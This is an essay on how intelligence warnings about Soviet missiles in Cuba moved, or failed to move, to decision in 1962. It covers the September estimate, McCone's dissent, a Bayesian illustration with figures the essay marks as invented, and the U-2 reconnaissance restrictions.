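# From warning to decision in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and whether AI governance has an equivalent

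## Who watched Cuba in 1962, and who had to be told?

The Cuban missile crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear-capable missiles that the Soviets had secretly shipped to Cuba. An American U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, photographed the first missile sites on 14 October. President John F. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and on 22 October announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. The United States had been watching the Soviet military build-up on the island since July. Less than a month before the photographs, its intelligence agencies had agreed that the Soviets were unlikely to send such missiles, while the head of the CIA kept telling his colleagues that they might.

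### Cuba after the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 Cuban exiles trained and equipped by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, Moscow's ally, and Castro's forces defeated them within days. President Kennedy had approved the plan. Absher, who worked on the Cuba estimates as a CIA analyst in 1962, counts the failure in *Mind-Sets and Missiles* (2009) among the reasons Khrushchev later thought he could get away with putting missiles on the island. The administration then began a second covert effort to remove Castro, Operation Mongoose, under the President's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy. In *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (2005), Holland thinks Castro's fears of American intervention were mistaken but grants that they had some basis. At home, Republicans were pressing the President to act on Cuba, and congressional elections were due in November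 1962.

The first ships of the Soviet build-up reached Cuban ports between 26 and 29 July, according to *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), a reconstruction that a CIA officer wrote for the agency's director a month after the missiles were discovered. Analysts noticed that the ships behaved like Soviet arms carriers and that some of them were passenger vessels. By 9 August the CIA was telling Kennedy about some 32 vessels, and by 27 September it had counted more than 100 voyages, about 85 of them probably carrying military hardware. But as late as 29 August the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, attributed the volume to planned increases in trade.

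Most of the early cargo was for repelling attackers: coastal-defence missiles, fighters, torpedo boats and, most importantly, the SA-2, an anti-aircraft missile that could shoot down a U-2. Washington called such weapons "defensive" and those that could strike the United States "offensive". The most important offensive weapons were medium-range and intermediate-range ballistic missiles (MRBMs and IRBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads about 1,020 and 2,200 nautical miles respectively. On 23 August Kennedy asked what each kind of weapon would mean if it appeared in Cuba. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, and Ray Cline, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, had an answer by 31 August. They judged that anti-aircraft missiles would seriously threaten reconnaissance flights but could not stop a determined American attack, while nuclear-armed missiles aimed at ground targets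 would be a very significant military threat to the continental United States.

The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons was political as well as military, and Kennedy drew it publicly in early September. It was never clear-cut, because light bombers did not fit neatly into either category, and a weapon that deters an invasion looks defensive to the government that fears one. Kent (1964), who led the CIA's estimators, admitted in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* that they had not pursued the idea that Moscow might send long-range missiles and still call them purely defensive.

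### How a report reached the President

John McCone, as Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), headed both the CIA and the wider community of intelligence agencies. These agencies got their information about Cuba from agents on the island, refugees, intercepted communications and cameras. Agents mostly had to report by letter, in secret ink or code, and the letters took days to arrive. Refugees had to find a way out of Cuba before the CIA could question them at the centre it had opened for this purpose in February 1962 at Opa-locka, near Miami.

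The CIA had plenty of reports about Cuba. Lehman counted 211 reports of missiles or missile-related activity there from before 1962, all of them false or misreadings of something else, and in September 1962 alone the CIA circulated more than eight hundred reports on activities inside the country. Analysts therefore checked the reports they could against film at the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), where specialists read reconnaissance photographs. Between the end of May and early October, NPIC examined 138 such reports. Only three described missile activity that it could not link to anti-aircraft or coastal weapons, and the photographs contradicted all three. From about 14 August, the CIA's current-intelligence office could not publish anything about missile bases until NPIC had examined it.

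One report that survived this scepticism came from a witness who saw trucks in Havana on 12 September towing long trailers with canvas over the load. The text of the report in the CIA's *Prelude to Crisis* gives the trailers' length as 65 to 70 feet. The witness sketched the missiles for an interrogator and then picked out the SS-4, a Soviet MRBM, from photographs. Lehman says that the CIA circulated the report on 21 September, but the agency's own document collection lists it under 27 September. A second account reached Washington on 27 September, describing a convoy that had been moving towards San Cristóbal, west of Havana, on 17 September. Analysts tentatively concluded that both witnesses had seen the same convoy, although the sightings were five days apart and the second witness estimated the trailers to be only half as long.

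They then asked for a photograph. The Committee on Overhead Reconnaissance (COMOR), through which several agencies chose targets for U-2s and satellites, kept a card for each suspect place in Cuba. Between 1 and 3 October, three weeks after the first sighting, analysts wrote a new card requesting a search for SS-4s in an area between four towns, including San Cristóbal.

COMOR could rank targets but not order flights. Requests for flights went to the Special Group (Augmented), the committee of senior officials that supervised covert action against Cuba, and then to the President. On 9 October the group put San Cristóbal first and Kennedy approved the flight, but bad weather delayed it until 14 October. NPIC had the film the next day, and that evening its director telephoned Cline, who told Bundy at about ten o'clock. The President heard the next morning. The *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile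 Threat in Cuba*, which specialists at NPIC and two technical intelligence committees wrote on 18 October, judged that the missiles near San Cristóbal were probably those "reported moving into this area during September".

Holland's account of the middle of this route is less orderly. Officers in Task Force W, the CIA unit that ran Mongoose, had another report, dated 7 September, from an agent who described secret work in the hills near San Cristóbal, and they used it to define the search area. Then, because they feared that the White House would discount a request from the CIA alone, they asked a DIA colonel, John Wright, to put it forward. Holland relies here on what one of those officers, Sam Halpern, remembered long afterwards. Lehman wrote from the files within weeks, but for the head of an agency whose conduct was in question. Holland and Lehman agree on the place and that it was chosen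 because of reports from human witnesses. Keeley (2022), in *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, goes further and doubts that the flight would have happened without those reports.

The CIA analysts working on Cuba and the Special Group knew little of what the other was doing. Few if any of the analysts had clearance for the U-2 programme, so they did not know that the September flights had avoided the area they wanted photographed. The Special Group probably first heard of the analysts' suspicion on 9 October. Lehman blames the delay of seven to ten days on paperwork designed for planned flights over the Soviet Union and never adapted to a fast-moving build-up.

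Kennedy had a quicker source, the President's Intelligence Checklist, which the CIA wrote for him and a few senior officials. But the Checklist's writers drew on a daily summary of Cuban reporting, and the agency heads, worried about leaks, had barred anything on offensive weapons from that summary. Lehman thought that without the ban, Kennedy might have learned of suspicious activity around San Cristóbal at most a little over a week sooner.

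### How an estimate reached him

A National Intelligence Estimate is a judgement agreed by the intelligence agencies, often about what a foreign government will do next, whereas a report records what somebody saw. A Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE) deals with an urgent question. The SNIE on Cuba followed from Kennedy's orders of 23 August. The next day Cline set the Board of National Estimates to work on it. The Board, led by Sherman Kent, was the senior CIA panel that drafted such papers. On 29 August Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, asked for an estimate on the same subject at the United States Intelligence Board (USIB), the committee of agency heads, and the Board of National Estimates combined the two requests. CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) describes the Board's task as assessing "the strategic and political significance" of the build-up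 and of any military capabilities that might follow.

Kent describes a process of eight or more stages. Research offices in the military and the State Department supplied material, a specialist staff drafted the estimate, the Board reviewed it, and agency representatives went through the text in a series of meetings before USIB approved it. He argued that the work was justified because it brought every relevant source to bear and produced either an agreed judgement or a clearly marked dissent. The Cuba estimate went through every stage. New photographs kept making the drafts out of date, so USIB postponed the matter on 7 September and approved SNIE 85-3-62 on 19 September. SNIE 85-3-62 judged Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba unlikely, and no agency dissented.

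McCone, the most senior doubter, was in France on his honeymoon from late August until 23 September. He received the conclusions by cable and sent back his reservations on 20 September, a day after the vote. Coffey notes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* that Kent had asked the drafters whether any of them agreed with McCone. None did, and his view never went into the paper.

Estimates did not bind their readers, and Lehman found no sign that anyone used this one to argue against reconnaissance flights. It had a less visible effect on the lower-level officers who wrote the CIA's daily reporting. They did not know that in August the President had discussed a possible missile base. His concern reached them only through the estimate, where they read that such a base was most improbable.

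### A correct warning that bound nobody

Strategic warning is notice that an adversary is preparing a major hostile move, given early enough for leaders to respond, and McCone supplied it. According to his own list, which McAuliffe (1992) printed in the CIA's volume of documents on the crisis, he raised the possibility of MRBMs on 10 August and again on 21 August with the secretaries of state and defence, and then with Kennedy on 22 and 23 August. He sent further cables from France in September. He could not see why the Soviet Union would build such expensive air defences unless it meant to hide something behind them. The warning was timely, since the first missile equipment did not reach the San Cristóbal sites until about mid-September.

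The recipient of a warning is the person or body the sender addresses and expects to act on it. McCone's recipients were about as well placed to act as anyone could be, and Kennedy's orders of 23 August followed directly from these conversations. The orders led to studies and more intelligence-gathering, but they did not settle what anyone would do about missiles, because nobody had seen any.

There was no obligated decision, meaning one that a named person must make once someone finds that a stated condition holds, so that doing nothing is a visible choice. General Marshall Carter, McCone's deputy, came close to the idea at USIB on 19 September. If the flights over Cuba stopped, he said, "the President would never know when the point of decision was reached". Carter assumed that such a point existed, that the decision would be Kennedy's, and that only further reconnaissance could show when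 that point had been reached.

Until then, those who heard McCone could treat his view as one opinion among several and not act on it. Under Secretary of State George Ball thought him too hard-line and suspicious, and McCone had weakened his own position by proposing, in the same August meetings, a staged provocation at the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. Kent believed that even if McCone had stayed in Washington, all of USIB would have opposed him, along with most of the President's advisers on the Soviet Union. Senator Kenneth Keating, a New York Republican, had even less influence. He spoke publicly of possible rocket installations on 31 August and of six missile bases on 10 October, but he refused to give McCone the details. According to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, Kennedy's cabinet was more inclined to dismiss the whole idea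 because Keating's claims were partisan.

There were reasons for this beyond complacency. Keeley argues that no policymaker would have accepted the missile thesis without evidence, and the 211 false reports support him. If every report had obliged the president to act, he would have confronted Moscow over missiles that did not exist. A duty to decide is tolerable only when it depends on a condition that somebody can check. Back in Washington, McCone attacked the limits on U-2 flights at the Special Group's meeting of 4 October. Five days later the group recommended only one flight over western Cuba, but that flight found the missiles. Coffey credits McCone's stubbornness and his access to the President, and adds that most important intelligence judgements have no such senior contrarian behind them.

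### Timeline, July to October 1962

Dates up to 16 October come from Lehman. The last two come from *13 Days Over Cuba*, an official history by NGA, the agency that succeeded NPIC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26–29 July | The first ships of the Soviet build-up reach Cuban ports. |
| 23 August | Kennedy orders studies of what Soviet missiles in Cuba would mean. |
| 29 August | A U-2 photographs SA-2 sites in western Cuba. |
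| 4 September | The White House publicly confirms the SA-2s. |
| 10 September | Senior officials restrict U-2 flights over the island. |
| About 17 September | The first MRBM equipment reaches the San Cristóbal sites. |
| 19 September | USIB approves SNIE 85-3-62. |
| 9 October | The Special Group (Augmented) recommends a flight over San Cristóbal. |
| 14 October | A U-2 photographs the MRBM sites. |
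| 16 October | Kennedy learns of the missiles. |
| 22 October | Kennedy tells the public and announces the quarantine. |
| 28 October | Khrushchev announces that he will dismantle and withdraw the missiles. |

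## Why did the September estimate judge missiles unlikely?

The estimate that USIB approved on 19 September 1962 opened with five conclusions, lettered A to E, which McAuliffe (1992) reprints in *CIA Documents on the Cuban Missile Crisis 1962*. In conclusion A, the intelligence agencies held that the Soviet Union valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was arming Castro to deter an American attempt to overthrow him. They thought Moscow understood that an offensive base might provoke the invasion it was trying to prevent. Conclusion B dealt with the weapons already arriving, which were strengthening Cuba's air and coastal defences. The danger the agencies saw was that Castro, feeling safer at home, would do more to stir up revolution in Latin America.

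In C and D they considered what Moscow might send next. They wrote in C that it might be tempted to send weapons it could present as defensive but which were more "offensive", such as light bombers, submarines and short-range missiles. They thought its decision would depend on whether it believed it could do so without provoking an American military reaction. C was partly right. On 10 October the CIA received photographs, taken two weeks earlier, of a Soviet ship off Cuba carrying crated Il-28 light bombers.

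Conclusion D was the one that proved wrong. The agencies granted that medium-range and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would bring the Soviet Union "considerable military advantage", as would a submarine base, which they thought more likely. But they judged that either would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and with Soviet policy as they understood it, and would mean that the Soviet Union had become far more willing to risk a clash with the United States. In conclusion E, on Latin America, they added that if an offensive base did appear, most governments in the region would expect the United States to eliminate it.

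Conclusion D contains neither a figure nor the word "unlikely". Kent later remembered the judgement as "highly unlikely", a phrase found in none of the five conclusions. A plainer version went to McCone in France by cable on 18 September. The State Department's historians list the cable as *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, although McCone was the recipient. It said that the draft discussed MRBMs in detail but judged them unlikely because of the risk of American intervention, unless Soviet policy changed radically, and that nothing yet indicated such a change.

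The body of the estimate was less dismissive than its conclusions. In the passages Lehman copied for his review, the estimators wrote that Soviet planners had almost certainly considered what bases in Cuba could add to their strategic strength, and that "this contingency must be examined carefully". They saw the attraction, since the Soviet Union had few intercontinental missiles and shorter-range missiles in Cuba could reach targets that its submarines could not. They also allowed that defying the United States in this way might benefit the Soviets a good deal politically "if they could get away with it", but judged that Moscow would almost certainly conclude that it could not. The agencies had therefore found a motive for sending the missiles but were wrong about what Khrushchev expected the Americans to do.

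### From arms deliveries to a forecast

The estimators had no direct evidence to work from. The only sign of Soviet preparations that Lehman found from before the deliveries began was an intercepted personal message of 11 April to a Russian in Cuba who had previously been at Kapustin Yar, a Soviet missile test range. Analysts had thought it too slight to publish. The first ballistic missiles probably arrived in Cuba between 7 and 15 September, but no eyewitness report of them had reached Washington when USIB voted. The day after the vote, the CIA circulated an agent's report of a remark made on 9 September about "many mobile ramps for intermediate range rockets".

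Without direct evidence, Kent explained, the estimators looked for "indicators", first in the cargo and then in the record of Soviet foreign policy. Their argument had four premises:

1. The weapons that analysts could identify were suited to defending Cuba.
2. The Soviet Union had never put such missiles on foreign soil, not even in its satellite states.
3. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises of the Cold War.
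4. The United States would react dangerously to missiles in Cuba, and the Soviet leaders knew it.

The second premise had shaped earlier papers. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on an estimate of January 1962, the agencies recognised that a Communist Cuba could house Soviet missile bases but thought this "unlikely for some time to come". On 1 August they forecast that Moscow would keep limiting its aid to defensive weapons, except possibly for a token number of light bombers. The September estimate was the third in about eight months to reach much the same conclusion.

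The August paper also called it unlikely that the Soviet bloc would station combat units "of any description" in Cuba. That forecast was already proving wrong while the estimators wrote the September estimate. A timetable that the CIA compiled after the missiles were found lists Soviet armoured groups arriving at four places on the island during the build-up. In early August, though, the President's Checklist reported that the CIA believed no combat troops were among the arrivals. The estimators had reasoned from past Soviet practice and did not know that it had changed.

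The fourth premise combines two claims. Anyone in Washington could see that Americans were angry about Castro, but the estimators had to infer that Khrushchev understood how deep that anger went and expected it to lead to force. According to Kent, they reasoned that the Soviets "must be aware" of American attitudes, but he gives no evidence that the Soviets were.

### What the false reports did

The 211 false alarms about missiles that Lehman counted from before 1962 were part of a longer history of false reports about Soviet weapons in Cuba. Before August 1960, Washington had received several hundred reports of weapons ranging from small arms to intercontinental missiles, although the Soviet Union had not yet supplied Cuba with any. Analysts learned to distrust such reports. Lehman writes that they were wary of a subject "with a history reaching back to our Man in Havana", a reference to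 Graham Greene's comic novel about an agent who invents secret weapons in Cuba.

From August 1962 the reports also became harder to interpret because refugees were now seeing real missiles in Cuba. These were anti-aircraft missiles, but an untrained observer could easily mistake one type for another. On 27 August the group that kept COMOR's target cards marked four farms near Sagua la Grande, in central Cuba, as suspected missile sites. Film from a U-2 flight two days later showed an SA-2 anti-aircraft site nearby, which seemed to explain the reports, and the group changed its card accordingly. The Soviets later built MRBM sites in the same area. Lehman points out that analysts who knew about the SA-2s might well have explained away any later report from there, although none came.

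One of these alarms reached Kennedy. By about 6 September CIA analysts suspected that a site at Banes, on the north-east coast, was for surface-to-surface missiles, and General Carter told the President and the secretaries of state and defence. No similar site had appeared in U-2 photographs of the Soviet Union. Another week of study showed that the missiles were short-range coastal-defence missiles, and the CIA printed the corrected finding on 18 September, the day before USIB voted.

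The system for checking reports could also give analysts too much reassurance. Between 14 August and mid-October, the CIA's current-intelligence office asked NPIC to check 25 reports that might have pointed to offensive weapons. In every case NPIC either found nothing or had no photographs of the place. Only finding nothing in the photographs counts against a report, but after many replies of both kinds an analyst could easily stop noticing the difference.

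### A worked illustration

Numbers make it easier to see what this history should have done to an analyst's judgement. The figures here are invented for illustration, and nobody in 1962 used them. Bayes's theorem is the rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

*odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of this evidence if missiles are coming ÷ chance of it if they are not)*

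The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. When it is close to 1, the evidence barely changes the odds, however alarming it sounds. Suppose an analyst begins in early August with a 5 per cent probability that nuclear missiles are coming, or odds of 1 to 19.

| Evidence, in order | Chance if missiles are coming | Chance if they are not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
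| Refugees report missiles | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 5.3% |
| U-2 photographs show no ballistic missile sites | 90% | 100% | 0.9 | 4.8% |
| Deliveries are unusually fast and Soviet crews come with them | 60% | 15% | 4 | 16.7% |

The refugee reports barely change the figure, because refugees would have reported missiles whether or not there were any. The photographs showing no missiles hardly change it either, because the last flight over western Cuba before the vote came more than two weeks before any MRBM equipment reached San Cristóbal. That flight would have found almost nothing even if the plan was well advanced. The pace of deliveries is the only item in the table that should change an analyst's mind, since it is much easier to explain if something larger than ordinary military aid is under way.

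A 17 per cent chance is still "unlikely", so an analyst who had weighed all the available evidence correctly could have reached the same conclusion. But a one-in-six chance of nuclear missiles off the coast of Florida calls for much closer surveillance than a one-in-twenty chance, and because the September estimate gave no figure, readers could not tell which the agencies meant.

The result also depends heavily on the initial probability. With the same evidence, someone who began at 1 per cent would end below 4 per cent, while someone who began at 20 per cent would end at almost 50 per cent. This may describe the disagreement between the Board of National Estimates and McCone, who had read most of the same reports.

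### McCone's cables from France

McCone set out his doubts in five cables, which he quoted in a memorandum of 31 October 1962 that the CIA later published. On 7 September he urged frequent reconnaissance and wrote of his "hunch" that the United States might face portable short-range missiles able to hit targets in its south-east. Three days later he repeated his August argument that such expensive defences made sense only if they were meant to hide something, and added that they seemed to exceed what the Soviets had given most of their satellite states. He thought the Soviets might install MRBMs once they had secured the island against overflights. He asked the Board to study the motives behind the defences.

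The Board sent him a preliminary answer on 11 September. It was "still persuaded" that there was a better explanation for the SA-2s than a wish to hide a later build-up, and it thought the Soviets would not consider an offensive build-up worth the risk of American intervention. It also said Cuba was leaking "like sieve" from ground observation alone, so shooting down aircraft would not keep a secret there. The Board added that a sudden crackdown on refugees and legal travel would be a strong sign that Moscow wanted to build up further in secret.

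This was a good test, and relevant evidence arrived within a day. On 12 September Carter cabled McCone that Castro had imposed strict censorship, and that news services had lost touch with their correspondents, some of whom might be in custody. By 27 September the Cuban government had barred Western reporters from leaving Havana without special permission. Refugees kept coming out, so the Board's condition had not been fully met. But the five conclusions did not include the test, which would have told other readers what signs to watch for.

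McCone continued to disagree. On 13 September he warned that if the defences were a prelude to offensive weapons, Washington might find it extremely difficult to carry out its declared policy once those weapons were in place, and that doing so could involve "unacceptable dangers". On 16 September he drew on what he had seen of American Thor missiles in Britain and Jupiters in Italy. He could imagine the Soviets packaging a missile with its equipment so that it was ready to fire a few hours after a crew had cleared a site and poured a modest concrete pad. On 20 September, after reading the conclusions, he asked the Board to reconsider the last sentence of D. He argued that a base in Cuba would give Moscow a strong trading position on every other critical issue, and that Moscow might take an unexpected risk to get that position.

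McCone turned out to be right, but the SA-2s were weaker evidence for his view than he made them sound. The Soviet Union was also supplying anti-aircraft missiles to Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, none of which was hiding nuclear weapons, and a government expecting an American invasion would want air defences anyway. The scale of the Cuban defences did support his view, since Indonesia's contract was for 14 SA-2 sites and by 8 September the CIA expected about 25 in Cuba, a much smaller country. If such defences were 1.5 times as likely under McCone's hypothesis as under the Board's, they would raise the 17 per cent in the illustration to about 23 per cent, and even that may count the SA-2s twice, since they were part of the build-up.

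McCone was also wrong on some points. He expected the missiles to arrive after the air defences were complete, but the Soviets moved them in while they were still working on the SA-2 network. His first cable was about short-range weapons, which the estimators also thought possible. A single correct dissent is little evidence of good judgement unless we know how often his other dissents were right. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) cites a scholarly study that finds "no interesting general lesson" in McCone's view.

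The estimators had treated the American reaction as fixed, but McCone saw that it depended on when the Americans found out. The Soviets would be taking a smaller risk if they could finish installing the missiles in secret, because Washington would then have to choose between accepting them and attacking missiles that were ready to fire. This reasoning was sound whatever the Soviets turned out to be doing. It did not prove that missiles were coming, but it justified what he mainly asked for in the cables, which was more reconnaissance and a harder look at Soviet motives.

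### Kent's defence

Sherman Kent answered his critics in the CIA's classified journal in 1964. He agreed that the Board had reached the wrong conclusion, but denied that it had been careless or that a different method would have done better. Kent distinguished facts that somebody knows but the analyst does not, such as the number of Soviet bombers, from matters that nobody knows because they lie in the future or no one has decided them yet. An estimate about the second kind can only be an educated guess.

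"We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake," Kent wrote. He thought estimators could usually predict a foreign leader's decisions if the leader was sane, had to discuss his decisions with others, understood his country's interests and traditions, and was well informed. They had been right in "hundreds of cases" on this basis. But he thought they would probably be wrong every time a leader departed so far from normal behaviour that his actions looked suicidal, if they had no hard evidence of it in advance.

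Kent objected to three other approaches the Board could have taken. It could have listed everything the Soviets might do without choosing among the possibilities, but he thought this useless to anyone who has to plan. It could have assumed the worst. Kent remarked that an estimator who does this is safe from congressional investigators, but his readers will either tire of his false alarms or take fright and make a drastically wrong decision. The Board could also have used "red teams", groups that play the enemy, but Kent was equally scornful of these. He knew of one intelligence service that had hired former Communists to act as the Kremlin, and they produced perfect Marxist solutions that no actual Soviet leader would have considered.

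His last argument was that events had partly vindicated the estimate. The American government reacted to the missiles as the estimators had expected, and by 28 October the Soviets had realised their own misjudgement of the United States.

### Where the defence gives way

The point about vindication is the weakest of these. The Board was estimating what Moscow would do, and that depended on how Moscow expected Washington to react, which could differ from how Washington did react. Smith, who reviewed Kent's article for the same journal, says it was an undocumented assumption that the Soviets understood American anger over Castro, and he finds no indication that anybody had challenged or tested it. He grants that Kent knew most of the traps that instructors now teach new analysts to avoid, including assuming that other people think as we do. But he thinks the Board fell into one anyway by imagining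 a Soviet leader who was "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor".

Smith also gives a reason to think Khrushchev was less erratic than Kent supposed. Khrushchev had calculated that once the missiles were operational, the United States would not dare to act when it discovered them. On that view, a leader could take American anger fully into account and still go ahead, and the anger was a reason to hurry and keep the missiles secret. McCone had described the same situation from the American side on 13 September. Khrushchev's calculation was wrong, and a CIA staff study later set out to explain why Moscow had expected "only a low degree of risk".

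Accounts of Khrushchev's motives differ. Kent speculated that the Bay of Pigs, the Berlin Wall and setbacks in Laos had persuaded the Soviets that American resolve was softening. Absher's view is similar. Smith, relying on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, says that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and feared above all that it would invade Cuba. If Smith is right, the Board correctly identified the motive in conclusion A but failed to see that missiles might serve it.

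Smith's remedies are less convincing than his diagnosis. He wants analysts to state their assumptions, compare rival hypotheses systematically and tell policymakers about outcomes that are improbable but would matter greatly. But he concedes it is debatable whether checking the assumption about American anger would have changed anyone's mind about Khrushchev, and he offers no evidence that his techniques would have led to a different answer in September 1962. They would at least have shown readers the weak premise. Stating the premise also answers Kent's complaint about crying wolf, because an estimator can make a definite forecast and still name the belief it rests on and the events that would overturn it.

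Kent's claim about the hundreds of successes is hard to assess because he did not list them. Chester Cooper, an assistant to Ray Cline in 1962, told an audience at CIA headquarters thirty years later that the record of such estimates "was not very good during that period" (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

### A pattern that had already broken

The most damaging criticism came from inside the CIA and did not depend on judging what Khrushchev was thinking. Lehman wrote that the estimators had given too little weight to the speed of the deliveries and to the high probability that Soviet personnel were manning the new installations. The estimators were still thinking of earlier aid programmes, in which the Soviets shipped weapons gradually while training local crews.

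For weeks, the President's Checklist had carried evidence that Cuba was different. On 4 August it reported that eleven ships were on their way and that, if they were carrying arms, the delivery would be not far short of everything sent in the first half of the year. By 29 August it had counted some 80 voyages by Soviet-bloc ships in six weeks. On 31 August it estimated that the SA-2 sites found so far would need between 1,500 and 2,000 bloc troops. On 18 September, the day before the vote, it expected the number of Soviet technicians to reach about 4,200. Three days later it reported that Moscow was canvassing its forces for volunteers to serve in Cuba, and commented that it had "never seen anything like it before".

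Even the old pattern was out of date. Indonesia had ordered submarines, bombers and missile boats as well as its SA-2s, all to be operated by Indonesian crews and delivered slowly enough to train them. In the summer of 1962 it was close to war with the Netherlands, an American ally, over West New Guinea. Moscow wanted the Indonesians to fight, so it sped up deliveries and let its own men operate some of the weapons. Six submarines with Soviet crews went on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. By mid-August, a month before USIB voted, the Soviet Union had accepted some risk of fighting an American ally for a gain that Lehman considered "something less than vital".

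Lehman made only modest claims for the comparison. The risk off New Guinea was far smaller than the risk in Cuba, and nobody had sent nuclear missiles to Indonesia, so the second premise still held. The third, about Soviet caution, was weaker. Unlike Smith's point about assumptions, this criticism does not depend on hindsight, because it rests on things the agencies could have known on 19 September. Kent's main defence does not rebut it, because the estimators could have noticed that Soviet behaviour had changed without foreseeing a blunder.

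### Why nobody revised it

The convoy reports that led analysts to San Cristóbal reached Washington in the last ten days of September. Kent thought that two or perhaps three of the reports received before 14 October should have "stopped the clock", but the Board did not reopen the estimate. Its rule was to reopen an estimate only when the subject was still important and firm new evidence pointed to a significant departure from what it had written. The Board and its partners produced between 50 and 80 estimates a year, and Kent feared that with a looser rule they would be revising them almost daily. He thought the new reports could have justified at most a softer phrase and a sentence or two about a possible danger, and he doubted that this would have moved anyone to urgent action.

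He also argued that a revision was unnecessary because policymakers were already getting the new reports as current intelligence. Lehman's findings contradict this. The CIA did circulate the individual reports, but the agency heads' ban kept its analysts from publishing their concern about San Cristóbal. A short note from the Board in late September might therefore have given senior officials information they could not read elsewhere.

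A softer phrase might have mattered more than Kent allowed, because readers judge each new report in the light of what they already believe. In the earlier illustration, a reader might have put the probability of missiles at about 5 per cent, or at 17 per cent after taking proper account of the pace of deliveries. A new report that was five times as likely if missiles were coming as if they were not would have raised the first figure to about 20 per cent and the second to about 50 per cent. Until the U-2's film came back in mid-October, the 19 September estimate was still the only agreed judgement that the agencies had given the President.

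## Why did it take a month to photograph the missiles?

A clear photograph of western Cuba would have settled the argument between McCone and the estimators. Lehman estimated that a camera could have caught MRBM equipment near San Cristóbal on 17 September at the earliest. A U-2 did not photograph it until 14 October, 27 days later. Republicans soon called the weeks between 5 September and 14 October, when no U-2 flew over western Cuba, the "photo gap". According to Holland, they took the name from the "missile gap" that Democrats had used against them in 1960.

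On 21 August, Bundy and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, heard McCone raise the possibility of MRBMs in Cuba. On 10 September they restricted the flights that could have shown whether he was right.

### The risk of losing a U-2

Since the spring of 1962 the CIA had been sending a U-2 over Cuba twice a month, usually from one end of the island to the other and back. By the summer these flights were so routine that the agency had stopped showing the Special Group the flight plans. This changed after the flight of 29 August found eight SA-2 sites in the western half of the island. An SA-2 had shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 over the Soviet Union in May 1960, which greatly embarrassed the US government.

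Two more incidents followed within ten days. On 30 August an American air force U-2 strayed over the Soviet island of Sakhalin for nine minutes. Kennedy apparently heard about it only when the Soviet protest arrived on 4 September, according to *Tuesday, September 4, 1962*, an annotated record of his taped meetings. On 8 September a U-2 flown by a pilot based in Taiwan disappeared over mainland China.

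Many people already thought such flights illegal or immoral. A CIA background paper that McCone sent out in 1963 (*Memorandum from McCone, February 27*) describes the mood of the previous September as "universal repugnance, or, at the very least, extreme uneasiness". The CIA also had very few U-2s and did not want to waste one. Its planners had started adapting to the SA-2s before anyone at the White House intervened. They reduced the fuel load so the aircraft could fly higher, planned to move its base from Texas to Florida, and studied short north–south crossings that would give missile crews less time to fire.

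### The meeting of 10 September

On the morning of 10 September Bundy sent three questions to James Reber, the chairman of COMOR, and asked for answers within half an hour:

1. How important was it for American intelligence to fly over Cuban soil?
2. How much would it lose if U-2s stayed offshore and photographed the island at an angle?
3. Did anyone planning these missions want to provoke an incident?

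*Carter diary entry, September 10* attributes the questions to Rusk and says Bundy passed them on. COMOR's members found the third question so provocative that they wondered whether they were supposed to answer it. Holland traces that question to the Bay of Pigs, after which Bundy and Rusk believed that the CIA and the Pentagon had trapped the President. McCone had given them another reason for suspicion three weeks earlier, when he proposed staging an incident at Guantánamo.

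Reber asked for more time, so Bundy called a meeting in his office for 5.45 that afternoon. Shortly before three o'clock he withdrew approval for the CIA's one remaining September flight. McCone was in France, so General Carter had to argue the agency's case against people who far outranked him.

Rusk asked Carter how he was supposed to negotiate over Berlin with all these U-2 incidents. Robert Kennedy, who wanted the flights to continue, asked Rusk whether he had no guts. But Rusk had serious arguments, including that if the Cubans or Soviets shot down a U-2, he expected Americans to demand an invasion while the rest of the world condemned the United States. He also wanted to protect the right to fly over international waters. The CIA's plan combined a long stretch offshore with two legs over Cuban territory, so if the aircraft came down after crossing Cuba, Washington could hardly claim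 it had been flying lawfully along the coast.

Rusk also suggested that offshore flights might be enough, because Cuba is so narrow. COMOR's experts told him that such flights would miss the interior. He reportedly answered, "Well, let's just give it a try." The flight of 7 October showed the experts were right. It passed along the north coast near the missile sites in central Cuba, but the photo-interpreters found no missiles in the film, presumably because of the angle.

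Bundy and Rusk agreed to flights over land on condition that there were no incidents and that the aircraft took the shortest possible routes and avoided the SA-2 sites. The group then replaced the CIA's proposal with four flights. Two would stay over international waters, one along the north coast of eastern Cuba and one along the south. A third would cross the Isle of Pines, off the south-west coast, and the fourth the eastern end of Cuba, to photograph Guantánamo and the unexplained missile site at Banes. Kennedy approved the programme the next morning. Lehman found no record that anyone at the meeting had mentioned MRBMs.

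### What the CIA had asked for

The flight that Rusk and Bundy cancelled would not have found the missiles, because its route did not go near San Cristóbal. Colonel Jack Ledford, who ran the CIA's U-2 operations, described the original proposal to McCone two months later in CIA's *Responses to DCI Questions Regarding 10 September Meeting in the White House* (1962). Carter's party had brought a small map showing a single route. The aircraft would have crossed the Isle of Pines, flown east along the south coast, turned north over the eastern end of the island to photograph Banes, and returned along the north coast. Lehman describes two long flights rather than one, but he too says they were meant to cover the parts of Cuba that the previous two missions had missed.

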